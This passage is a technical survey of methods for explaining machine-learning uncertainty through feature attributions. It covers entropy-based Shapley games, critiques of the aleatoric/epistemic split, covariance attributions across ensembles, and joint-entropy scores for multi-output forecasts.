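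Some critics doubt that feature scores can be trusted at all. Watson and colleagues cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) among works arguing that a large score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be important. The objection also applies to scores that explain uncertainty. In the example where Z is the standard deviation of Y, let h be that standard deviation. If Z is 0.5, its score is zero because 0.5 is the average, even though Z alone determines the uncertainty.

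They reply that each marginal contribution in the entropy games has a clear meaning because it measures the dependence between a feature and the outcome. But users see only averages of these contributions, and the theorem they rely on does not cover v_H*, the game used in the experiments.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Step 2 of the procedure treats total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but deny that the two terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this objection in a footnote but keep the split because it is widely used.

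The central example is a model with no information about a yes-or-no outcome, so that every probability of yes from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The formula classifies 0.72 bits of its uncertainty as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic, although one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. A model for which only the probabilities 0 and 1 are possible, and equally plausible, has more information, yet its epistemic uncertainty is a full bit. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate forecasts rather than ignorance.

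The same problem affects attributions. Suppose a model has learned that patients under 80 recover with a probability of 0.95 but has no data on older patients. If half of the reference cases are over 80 and no other feature matters, age gets an aleatoric score of +0.22 bits and an epistemic score of +0.14 bits for an older patient. A doctor would conclude that the uncertainty due to age is mostly noise that more data could not remove, although the model has no evidence of noise in this group.

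Decisions based on the split can go wrong in the same way. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding explanations of a prediction if epistemic uncertainty is high, and showing a counterfactual if only aleatoric uncertainty is high. With the entropy split, this rule might show a counterfactual for the older patient when it should show nothing.

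Epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the forecasts lie between 0 and 1, not just on how far apart they are. Two ensemble members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.03 bits, while two that predict 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.11 bits. A feature that raises both forecasts by 0.4 therefore gets a positive epistemic score, even though the gap between them stays the same.

Spreading the candidate forecasts further apart without moving their average always raises the epistemic part, because entropy is a concave function of the probability and the spread therefore lowers the average entropy. Wimmer and colleagues also criticize the measure on the mistaken ground that such a spread can fail to raise the epistemic part. The two sets of forecasts in their counterexample have different averages, 0.70 and 0.50.

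*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats all three criticisms and splits the variance of each class instead of the entropy. This removes the dependence on location, since both pairs of forecasts have a variance of 0.01, but it doesn't solve the problem of ignorance. If every probability is equally plausible, two thirds of the total variance still counts as aleatoric, and the epistemic variance is 0.083, compared with 0.25 for the model that is sure the probability is either 0 or 1.

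In practice, the aleatoric estimate also depends on how much data the model was trained on. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks on between 1 and 100 percent of two image datasets, and the estimate fell as the data grew in three out of four cases. It also fell with more data for Chai's ship photographs.

#### How closely the estimates move together

The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) traces much of the trouble to conflicting definitions. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, some researchers call the resulting error aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it as long as the model must be a line. Others call it epistemic because a better kind of model would remove it. The second model in InfoSHAP's two-model method for regression cannot separate this error from noise,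 so anyone using the method has to choose between these definitions.

In 2024 experiments with many kinds of image classifier, Mucsányi and colleagues observed that the two estimates often rank inputs alike. Kirchhof and colleagues report that the rank correlations lay between 0.8 and 0.999.

More recent evidence is less discouraging. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the features of 13 real datasets but simulated the outcomes, so that they could compute the true uncertainties. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the variance that a correct Bayesian analysis would leave, and found that its true values had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the true noise. Since the two tend to be high for the same inputs, a good method's estimates of them should also be somewhat correlated. The correlation between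 the two estimates was 0.36 for ensembles of networks, 0.50 for dropout networks and 1.00 for a boosted-tree method that predicts both uncertainties directly.

Across 17 methods, the estimates' rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, where the true value also included the model's own errors. All of these tests were on regression, so they are not direct evidence for the entropy split that Watson and colleagues use for classifiers.

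Another response is to train the two parts separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks in which one set of parameters learns to predict errors and another learns how much human labellers disagree. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two parts on five benchmarks. Low correlation doesn't show that the estimates are good, since two sets of random numbers are also uncorrelated. Wizgall and colleagues also found that the least entangled methods were not always the most accurate. But attributions for such a network would at least have a clear meaning, because each part is trained to predict something specific.

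#### The size of the ensemble

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are mathematically impossible for an ensemble of N members. The restriction applies where aleatoric uncertainty is at most 1/N bits, so it covers a wider range in smaller ensembles. They prove the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more.

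Suppose the five members of an ensemble give yes an average probability of 2 percent, so the total entropy is 0.14 bits. They disagree most if four give 0 and the fifth gives 10 percent. Even then, 0.09 bits are aleatoric, so at most about a third of the total can be epistemic. The limit rises to 49 percent with ten members and to 100 percent with 50, because one of the 50 can give yes a probability of 100 percent while the others give 0.

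A feature that makes a small ensemble more confident may get a lower epistemic score simply because the ensemble's members have less room to disagree. In experiments with image classifiers, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20 percent for the largest networks and rose with the number of ensemble members. It is worth recomputing epistemic attributions with a larger ensemble before relying on them.

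#### Whether more data would help

Even when an epistemic score is correct, more of the same data may not reduce the uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a machine that has two modes. In mode 0, the outcome is a coin flip. In mode 1, it depends entirely on a hidden switch, which is equally likely to be on or off. If all the training data come from mode 0, they contain no information about the switch, so the epistemic uncertainty in mode 1 stays at 1 bit however many cases there are, although a single observation in mode 1 would remove it.

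An attribution would be useful here for deciding where to collect the next observation. The epistemic uncertainty is zero in mode 0, so the mode's score in mode 1 is the full bit. But the score has to be estimated, and Young also proves that the disagreement within an ensemble can vanish while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. InfoSHAP would then have no estimated uncertainty to attribute.

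In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues treat the entropy terms as estimators that can be poor but still useful. The epistemic term estimates how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data. In some published results with little data, this estimate was less accurate than simply assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the term still works well in active learning because it estimates the short-run gain from the next label better than it estimates the effect of unlimited data.

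This suggests that an epistemic attribution shows only which features make the ensemble's members disagree about an input, and so make a label there informative. An aleatoric attribution shows only which features make the members' own forecasts less certain, whether from noise or from ignorance. Showing that more data would remove the uncertainty requires a separate test: training the model on additional cases like the one in question and computing the scores again. Chai ran such a test with the ship photographs, but Watson and colleagues did not.

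## Attributing disagreement among the members of an ensemble

If an epistemic score shows only which features make an ensemble's members disagree, it makes sense to explain that disagreement directly. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) explain each member's prediction separately and measure how the explanations vary across the ensemble. The method works for any uncertainty estimate that equals the variance of several predictions, whether these come from separately trained networks or from repeated passes with dropout. It needs one explanation per member, so computation grows linearly with the size of the ensemble.

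### From products of predictions to a covariance matrix

Let y₁, …, y_M be the members' predictions and ȳ their average. Multiplying out the squares in the variance leaves only products of two predictions:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(y_m-\bar y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m y_m^2 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{m'} y_m y_{m'}$$

For two members, the variance is ¼y₁² + ¼y₂² − ½y₁y₂. So if we can attribute each product to the features, we can attribute the variance by adding up the results with the same weights.

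A product of two predictions generally involves pairs of features. Suppose one member predicts 2x₁ + x₂ and the other predicts −x₂. Their product is −2x₁x₂ − x₂², and the term −2x₁x₂ belongs to x₁ as much as to x₂. Bley and colleagues therefore score every pair. If R_{m,i} is the score of feature i in the explanation of member m, the product of y_m and y_{m'} gives the pair (i, j) a score of R_{m,i}R_{m',j}. This rule follows from the algebra if the members are linear. For other networks it is a choice, which Bley and colleagues justify by the properties it preserves. Adding up all the products with their weights gives

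$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m R_{m,i}R_{m,j} - \bar R_i \bar R_j = \mathrm{Cov}_m(R_i, R_j)$$

which is the covariance of the two features' scores across the members.

At x = (1, 2), the member with weights (2, 1) predicts 4 and the member with weights (0, −1) predicts −2. Their average is 1 and their variance is 9. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times its value, so the members' scores are (2, 2) and (0, −2). The first feature's scores lie 1 above and below their average, and the second feature's lie 2 above and below theirs, in the same direction:

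$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four entries add up to 9. Bley and colleagues call this property conservation. It holds whenever each member's scores add up to its prediction, because the covariances sum to the variance of the summed scores. Bley and colleagues also show that a feature with a score of zero in every member gets zeros throughout its row and column.

Now let the weights be (2, −1) and (0, 1). The predictions are 0 and 2, with a variance of only 1, and the matrix is

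$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

These members disagree about each feature as much as the first pair did, but the member that gives x₁ a higher score gives x₂ a lower one, so most of the disagreement cancels.

For any linear members, C_ij equals x_i x_j times the covariance of the weights on features i and j. A feature contributes only if its value isn't zero and the members disagree about its weight, so the scores depend on where the feature's scale has its zero. For example, a freezing temperature gets no score when entered as 0 °C but can get one when entered as 32 °F. Bley and colleagues centred each feature on its training average in their benchmark, so a feature with a value near its average tends to get a small score.

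Conservation also fails if the members have different intercepts. If two linear models have the same weights but intercepts of 1 and 3, their predictions have a variance of 1 at every input, but their matrix contains only zeros. Neural networks have similar constants in every layer, so in practice the entries may not add up exactly to the variance.

### One score per feature

With 1,000 features, the matrix has a million entries. Bley and colleagues propose two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. The diagonal summary keeps only the variances C_ii and ignores the interactions. The marginal summary adds up each row, which splits every interaction equally between its two features:

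| | Weights (2, 1) and (0, −1) | Weights (2, −1) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 9 | 1 |
| Diagonal scores | 1 and 4, total 5 | 1 and 4, total 5 |
| Marginal scores | 3 and 6, total 9 | −1 and 2, total 1 |

The diagonal scores are the same for both ensembles, although the variance of one is nine times that of the other. The scores sum to only part of the variance in the first ensemble and to five times the variance in the second. They can't be negative, so they can't show when a feature reduces uncertainty.

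The marginal scores are Shapley values, where the payoff for a set of features is the variance of their combined scores. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves this for the equivalent problem of dividing a portfolio's risk among its assets. In the second ensemble, x₁ raises the variance from 0 to 1 if it is added first and lowers it from 4 to 1 if it is added after x₂, so its Shapley value is the average of +1 and −3, which is −1. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with the same matrix and interpret the negative value as a reward for hedging a risk. The diagonal score is what a feature adds when it is added first, so it measures the uncertainty the feature would cause if no other feature contributed.

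Marginal scores are covariances with the total, so merging several features produces one whose marginal score is the sum of theirs. The diagonal summary lacks this property. Suppose we divide a feature whose score has a variance of 4 into four identical parts, each with a quarter of the score. Each part has a marginal score of 1, so the total is still 4. But each part's diagonal score is only 0.25, so the diagonal total falls to 1. In a photograph, the diagonal summary can therefore understate an object's contribution when the scores of its pixels rise and fall together.

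### A benchmark on seven datasets

The method needs an existing technique to explain each member's prediction, and Bley and colleagues use two. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the prediction with respect to that feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network, and at each layer divides a neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. The resulting uncertainty methods are called CovGI and CovLRP.

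The benchmark uses feature flipping on seven regression datasets, including house prices, wine quality and French electricity prices. For each of the 100 test cases with the highest uncertainty, Bley and colleagues replaced the features one after another, starting with the highest score, and recorded the remaining variance. The replacement values were drawn to fit the features not yet replaced. A smaller area under this curve means that the uncertainty fell sooner. They tested ensembles of ten networks, and single networks that they ran ten times with dropout. The average areas were:

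| Method | Deep ensembles | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP applied to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient × Input applied to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
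| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

CovLRP with the diagonal summary was best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets in each setting. The exceptions were kin8nm with deep ensembles, where sampled Shapley values did better (0.357 against 0.375), and Seoul's bicycle rentals with dropout, where CovGI's diagonal did better (0.584 against 0.594). Sensitivity analysis, the gradient method of Depeweg and colleagues, had the worst average in both settings. In the first ensemble above, it would give both features the same score, because the variance there, (x₁ + x₂)², has the same slope in both directions.

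Bley and colleagues credit the results to the inclusion of second-order effects, meaning the terms that involve products of features. But the comparison between CovGI and plain Gradient × Input suggests a narrower explanation. Applied directly to the variance, Gradient × Input gives

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial x_i} = \frac{2}{M}\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)\,x_i\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i} = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_m(R_i, y)$$

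If each member's scores add up to its prediction, this is twice the marginal score of CovGI, so both methods rank the features identically. Their average results are almost the same, at 0.338 and 0.343 for deep ensembles and 0.432 and 0.434 for dropout. CovGI does better than the plain method only when it leaves out the interactions. The covariance matrix is useful mainly because it separates the interactions from the effects of single features.

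The diagonal summary beat the marginal one in 27 of 28 comparisons across both techniques and both kinds of ensemble. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are informative only near the original input and become unreliable as the test replaces more features. The linear example supports this. If x₁ changes from 1 to −1 in the first ensemble, its interaction with x₂ changes from 2 to −2 and the variance falls from 9 to 1, but the diagonal entries stay at 1 and 4.

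This makes the diagonal a good guide to the order in which to replace many features. The benchmark doesn't test whether the sizes of the scores are right, since only their order affects the curve. Schiller and colleagues later questioned how reliable feature flipping is.

### Photographs without hats or glasses

Bley and colleagues also tested whether more data would remove the uncertainty, which replacing features in a test case does not show. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They removed every photograph with glasses from the training data and trained five networks to classify faces as male or female. They then continued training a copy of the ensemble on the removed photographs, and repeated the experiment with hats. Accuracy rose from 97.9 to 98.2 percent for glasses and from 98.0 to 98.3 percent for hats.

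For each experiment, they took the test images containing the missing feature and selected the 100 whose uncertainty had fallen most. They used outlines of the glasses, hats and other parts of each image to add up the diagonal CovLRP scores for each part. The missing feature was a main source of uncertainty before the extra training, and its contribution fell sharply afterwards.

This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the experimenters created the gap in the data and then filled it. However, it covers only the cases where filling the gap helped most. A user who doesn't know what is missing would have to find the pattern among all the uncertain images, including those that are uncertain for other reasons. Bley and colleagues didn't run any other attribution method on these images, so the experiment doesn't show that the covariance approach is needed to find a missing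 hat.

### Electricity prices during a storm

The other application is to German electricity prices. Ten networks predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices from past prices, renewable production and electricity demand, including forecasts of production and demand for that day. Bley and colleagues trained the networks on data from 2019 and examined February 2020, when Storm Sabine caused extremely high wind power generation. When there are several outputs, the method sums the variances and their covariance matrices over the outputs.

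An input of zero always gets a score of zero, so each value x was first replaced with four values (1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x) that can't all be zero. During the storm, negative past prices, high renewable production and low demand contributed to the uncertainty. The matrix also showed strong positive interactions between high production and low demand around midnight.

This led Bley and colleagues to suspect that the networks were responding to residual demand, which is total demand minus renewable production. When residual demand is low, operators of fossil-fuel plants have to make expensive cuts to their output, and some may prefer to sell electricity below cost. Prices then depend less on supply and demand. Across all of February, uncertainty was higher when residual demand was low, and production and demand contributed most to the uncertainty at those times.

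The interactions helped to form this hypothesis, and a diagonal map would have omitted them. The conclusion about the market is less secure. Bley and colleagues use the ensemble's disagreement as a measure of price volatility, but the networks may have disagreed simply because they had seen few such storms in one year of data. If the training data included many examples of low residual demand, well-trained networks could agree on the average price even if prices were volatile. Comparing the networks' errors with their disagreement, or training on several more years, would help to distinguish these explanations. The test on February is also not independent, because it includes the three days that suggested the hypothesis.

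### When different explanations mean an uncertain prediction

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) uses the distribution of explanations across sampled networks to study how reliable an explanation is, as Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye do.

Bykov and colleagues prove that, for plain gradients, integrated gradients and one version of LRP, the average of the members' explanations equals the explanation of the average prediction. In the first linear ensemble, the average scores are 1 and 0, which add up to the average prediction of 1, while the covariance explains the prediction's variance.

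Grouping similar explanations can reveal different patterns of reasoning that an average would hide. For one picture of trousers, a dropout network's explanations fell into seven groups. Another option is to compute percentiles of each pixel's score across the sampled networks. If the 5th percentile is positive, the pixel is evidence for the class in at least about 95 percent of them. The map of 5th percentiles is called the Intersection. The map of 95th percentiles, called the Union, also includes pixels that are evidence for the class in only a few networks.

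They tested the maps on handwritten digits placed over unrelated photographs, where only the digit should matter. The results for an ensemble of 100 networks were:

| Map | AUC for separating digit from background | Share of positive scores on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the Union covers the object best, while the Intersection selects fewer but safer pixels. The AUC values also suggest that the networks' scores vary most on the digit. Wide variation in both directions would explain why the digit's pixels rank near the top of the Union and near the bottom of the Intersection. The Union may therefore succeed partly because it detects disagreement about a pixel rather than the pixel's importance.

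On microscope images of lung tissue, the 99th percentile located cancer cells better than the average did (AUC 0.72 versus 0.66). A pathologist could use the 99th-percentile map to avoid overlooking small tumours, and the Intersection map to find the evidence on which the networks agree. But neither map shows why the diagnosis itself is uncertain.

Explanations can differ even when every member of an ensemble makes the same prediction. Suppose one member gives two features scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. Both predict 2, so the variance of the predictions is zero, but each feature's score has a variance of 1. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* describes a real case.

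In a 2026 paper, three versions of a network correctly identify a disturbance in an electrical signal as flicker combined with a drop in voltage. The versions differ in whether the flicker, the drop or both led to that answer.

In the example with scores of 2 and 0, the covariance between the features is −1, so the entries of the matrix add up to zero and both marginal scores are zero. The diagonal scores are both 1, which wrongly suggests uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues set two conditions for using the diagonal: the method must be linear, and its scores must add up to the prediction. These conditions ensure that the entries of the whole matrix add up to the variance, but not that the diagonal entries do. Such cases may be unusual, since *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong correlations between epistemic uncertainty and the stability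 of explanations.

When a method compares an input with a reference point, the entries of the matrix are certain to add up to the variance only if the members make the same prediction at the reference. Suppose two members both predict 5 for an input, but at the reference one predicts 1 and the other predicts 3. The integrated gradients add up to 4 for the first member and 2 for the second, so the entries of the matrix add up to 1, although the variance of the predictions for the input is 0.

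Estimating Shapley values by random sampling adds variance across members. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is about 0.25 even when all the members are identical. Using the same random feature orders and fill-in values for every member would remove this variance, because identical members would then get identical scores.

Even when all these conditions hold, the matrix explains only the variance of the members' predictions, which is the epistemic term in the law of total variance. In Watson and colleagues' example, Y has mean X and standard deviation Z. If every member has learned the correct mean, they all predict X and ignore Z, so Z gets a score of zero however noisy Y is. Bley and colleagues leave extending their method to networks that predict their own uncertainty for future work. Iversen and colleagues explain the noise more directly.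 They add an output for its variance to a trained network and apply ordinary attribution methods to that output.

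## Attributing the uncertainty of several outputs at once

Many forecasts have several outputs, such as the electricity price in each hour of the next day. Bley and colleagues explain such a forecast by adding up the variances of the 24 prices. The sum does not reflect whether a high price in one hour makes a high price in the next more likely. Koenen and colleagues extend entropy attribution to several outputs and give each feature a separate score for its effect on the dependence between the outputs.

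Suppose a forecast has two normal outputs, each with a variance of 1. Their joint entropy in nats is

$$H(Y_1,Y_2) = \log(2\pi e) + \tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is their correlation. If ρ is 0, each output has an entropy of 1.42 and the joint entropy is 2.84. If ρ rises to 0.92, each output's entropy stays at 1.42, but the joint entropy falls by 0.94, to 1.90. Learning one output now reduces the standard deviation of the other from 1 to 0.39. A feature that controls only the correlation therefore has a large effect on the forecast, yet it scores zero if we explain the outputs separately.

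In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) consider games whose payoff is a list of numbers, one for each output. They prove that any attribution rule with Shapley's four properties must treat each output as a separate game, so switching to another rule with those properties would not help. Koenen and colleagues keep Shapley's rule and use joint entropy as the payoff. Joint entropy is a single number that depends on all the outputs together, so ordinary Shapley values can divide it.

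### Three games and a cross-component term

For outputs Y₁, …, Y_T in a fixed order, Koenen and colleagues define three payoffs for a set S of known features:

$$v^{(t)}(S,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y_t \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

$$v^{(t\mid<t)}(S,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

$$v^{\text{joint}}(S,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

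The marginal game measures the uncertainty of one output without considering the others. The sequential game measures how uncertain an output remains once the earlier ones are known, and the joint game measures the uncertainty of the whole forecast.

Two propositions link the games. The joint entropy equals the entropy of the first output, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. Shapley values are linear in the payoffs, so a feature's joint score is the sum of its sequential scores:

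$$\phi_j^{\text{joint}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_j^{(t\mid<t)}$$

The other proposition uses total correlation, the amount by which the separate entropies add up to more than the joint entropy:

$$\mathrm{TC}(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y_t \mid x) - H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T \mid x)$$

It is zero if the outputs are independent at that input and positive otherwise. A game with total correlation as its payoff gives each feature a cross-component score, which satisfies

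$$\phi_j^{\text{TC}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_j^{(t)} - \phi_j^{\text{joint}}$$

Suppose one feature sets the standard deviation of both outputs to 1 or 2, and another sets their correlation to 0 or 0.92. All four combinations are equally likely. At an input with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.92, the scores in nats are:

| Feature | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 2 given output 1 | Joint | Cross-component |
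|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the spread | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Controls the correlation | 0 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0.47 |

The sequential scores depend on the order of the outputs. If output 2 came first, the −0.47 would belong to output 1. A time series has a natural order, but a set of medical test results may not. Without a natural order, only the other scores have a clear meaning.

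A negative joint score can also mislead, because the sum of the outputs can become more uncertain even as their joint entropy falls. For two outputs with unit variance, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.92 lowers the joint entropy but raises the standard deviation of the sum from 1.41 to 1.96. At a correlation of −0.92, the joint entropy is the same as at 0.92, but the standard deviation of the sum is 0.40. The cross-component score measures how much a feature strengthens the dependence but not whether the outputs move together or in opposite directions, which someone who has to meet the day's total electricity demand needs to know.

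### Estimating the entropies

Computing each payoff requires the entropy of the forecast at many completed inputs. If the model returns a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the joint entropy is ½ log((2πe)^T det Σ), and the marginal and sequential entropies have similar formulas.

DeepAR (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) is a recurrent network that forecasts one step at a time, using the steps before it. It provides a formula for the next step's distribution, so averaging that distribution's entropy over simulated paths gives the sequential entropies. These sum to the joint entropy. The marginal entropies are harder to compute because a later step's marginal distribution is a mixture over all the paths that could lead to it.

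For models that only return simulated paths, Koenen and colleagues consider three estimators. The simplest fits a multivariate normal distribution to the paths. A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance matrix, so with enough paths this method overestimates the entropy of any non-normal forecast. With few paths, the determinant of the estimated covariance matrix tends to be too small, which biases the entropy estimate downwards. For 12 normal outputs, the estimate is about 0.9 nats too low with 50 paths and 0.02 with 2,000.

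A Gaussian copula allows each output's distribution to have its own shape. The method estimates each distribution separately, converts the values to normal scores by rank, and measures the correlations between these scores. It misses any dependence that the correlations don't capture. For example, if the second output always has the same size as the first but a random sign, the correlation is zero and the method finds no dependence. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* (Ince, Giordano and colleagues, 2016) describes its copula estimate as a lower bound on the true mutual information for this kind of reason.

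The nearest-neighbour method makes no assumption about the distribution's overall shape. It measures the distance from each path to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is large when the forecast is spread out. The classical version treats the probability density as constant within that distance. According to *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator* (Lombardi and Pant, 2015), this overestimates the entropy of strongly correlated outputs, because the paths occupy only a thin slice of the region around each path.

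The error also grows with the number of outputs. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (2016) shows that in four or more dimensions, bias generally keeps the basic version from reaching the best possible accuracy, even in large samples. For smooth distributions, the main part of the bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d) for n samples in d dimensions. With 12 outputs, halving that part takes 64 times as many paths.

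Koenen and colleagues checked the estimators on DeepAR networks, using the networks' own formulas as a reference. When each step had a normal distribution, the normal fit and the copula were both accurate, and the nearest-neighbour method improved more slowly as they added paths. When the steps had a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, the normal fit became worse with more paths, because its downward bias had been offsetting the error from assuming the wrong shape. The copula substantially reduced the error from the wrong shape. An error that is the same for every set of features cancels in the Shapley values, so the scores can be more accurate than the entropies used to compute them.

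### A test with known roles, and bicycle rentals

An artificial test had four normal outputs and four features with known roles. Feature x₁ affected only the means, x₂ only the variances, x₃ both the variances and the correlations, and x₄ only the correlations. The variance of output t was exp(0.5x₂t + 0.8x₃). Koenen and colleagues explain an input where x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The correct marginal scores for the four outputs are therefore 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 nats for x₂, and 0.40 nats each for x₃. Neighbouring outputs have a correlation of 0.92.

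The scores matched the features' roles. Feature x₁ scored zero in every game, and x₂ and x₃ dominated the marginal scores. Feature x₄ scored zero in the marginal games but made the largest negative contribution to the sequential scores. The paper's wording suggests that x₄'s cross-component score was also negative, but by the second proposition it must be positive, because x₄'s marginal scores are zero and its joint score is negative.

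Koenen and colleagues applied the method to the true distribution instead of a trained model, using exact entropy formulas. The test therefore confirms that the definitions separate the roles as intended, but it doesn't show how well the method works when a model has to learn the correlations.

They next trained a boosted-tree model on public bicycle rental data. It predicted rentals in eight two-hour blocks between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. from eight features, including the weather at 6 a.m. and the previous day's rentals. On one workday, low morning humidity reduced the uncertainty about rentals in nearly every block. Humidity's sequential scores were smaller because rentals in the earlier blocks already provided part of the same information.

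On a weekend day, the morning temperature had a negative joint score and a strongly positive cross-component score, so it made the whole day's pattern more predictable and the blocks more dependent on each other. The joint and cross-component scores add up to the total of the marginal scores. If they were −0.5 and 0.8 nats, for example, the marginal scores would total 0.3 nats, so the temperature would make the separate blocks less certain overall even though it lowered the joint entropy.

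Across the test set, whether it was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the joint entropy. The opposite was true of morning temperature and humidity. These results depend on the model's learned covariance matrix, whose 36 distinct entries vary with the features. The training data covered fewer than 600 days, and the experiment did not test whether the learned correlations were right.

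### Comparing DeepAR with Chronos

The last experiment compares DeepAR with Chronos, a general forecasting model that can forecast a new series without further training. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) trained language-model architectures on a large collection of time series. The model sorts values into about 4,000 bins and predicts each step's bin from the previous ones, so its forecast distributions can take any shape, including one with several peaks.

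Both models predicted electricity use in the 12 two-hour blocks of a day from the previous week. Koenen and colleagues grouped the 87 inputs into six players: the hour, the weekday, the month, the last 24 hours of use, the three days before that, and the rest of the week. They then calculated the cross-component share for 100 forecasts:

$$\frac{\sum_j |\phi_j^{\text{TC}}|}{\sum_j |\phi_j^{\text{joint}}| + \sum_j |\phi_j^{\text{TC}}|}$$

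The share is zero if the features affect only the individual outputs, and one half if they affect only the dependence between them. DeepAR and Chronos were about equally accurate, with mean absolute errors of 0.127 and 0.13, but Chronos had a much higher share. Koenen and colleagues conclude that the share shows how much joint structure a forecaster has learned.

The scores don't support that conclusion, because they explain only how an input differs from a typical one. If a model predicted a correlation of 0.92 between neighbouring blocks at every input, its total correlation would never vary and its share would be zero. DeepAR's share may be low because the model learned strong dependence that hardly changes from day to day. Comparing the models' average total correlation would answer the question more directly.

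Chronos ignores calendar information, so the correct scores for three of its six players are zero, while DeepAR can use all six.

The similar accuracy also doesn't show that either model's dependence is realistic, since the mean absolute error is calculated for each block separately. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) tests dependence with the variogram score, which compares how much values differ between time steps in simulated paths and in the real series. A model could have a high cross-component share and still do badly on this test.

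The copula and nearest-neighbour estimates of the share were close to the reference for DeepAR but differed substantially for Chronos. Koenen and colleagues suggest that Chronos's forecasts may not fit a Gaussian copula and that the nearest-neighbour estimate may also be biased.

The bins may add to the problem. Each is about 0.7 percent as wide as the series' average level. If a forecast has a standard deviation of 15 percent of that level, about 19 of 1,000 simulated values fall into the fullest bin. The experiment used the distance from each value to its fifth-nearest neighbour, which is then zero for many values, so its logarithm is undefined. Software has to break these ties, for instance by adding a little noise, and the amount of noise affects the estimated entropy.

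### Limits of the hierarchy

Like the experiments by Watson and colleagues, the games use v_H*, so they explain only why a forecast is more or less uncertain than usual.

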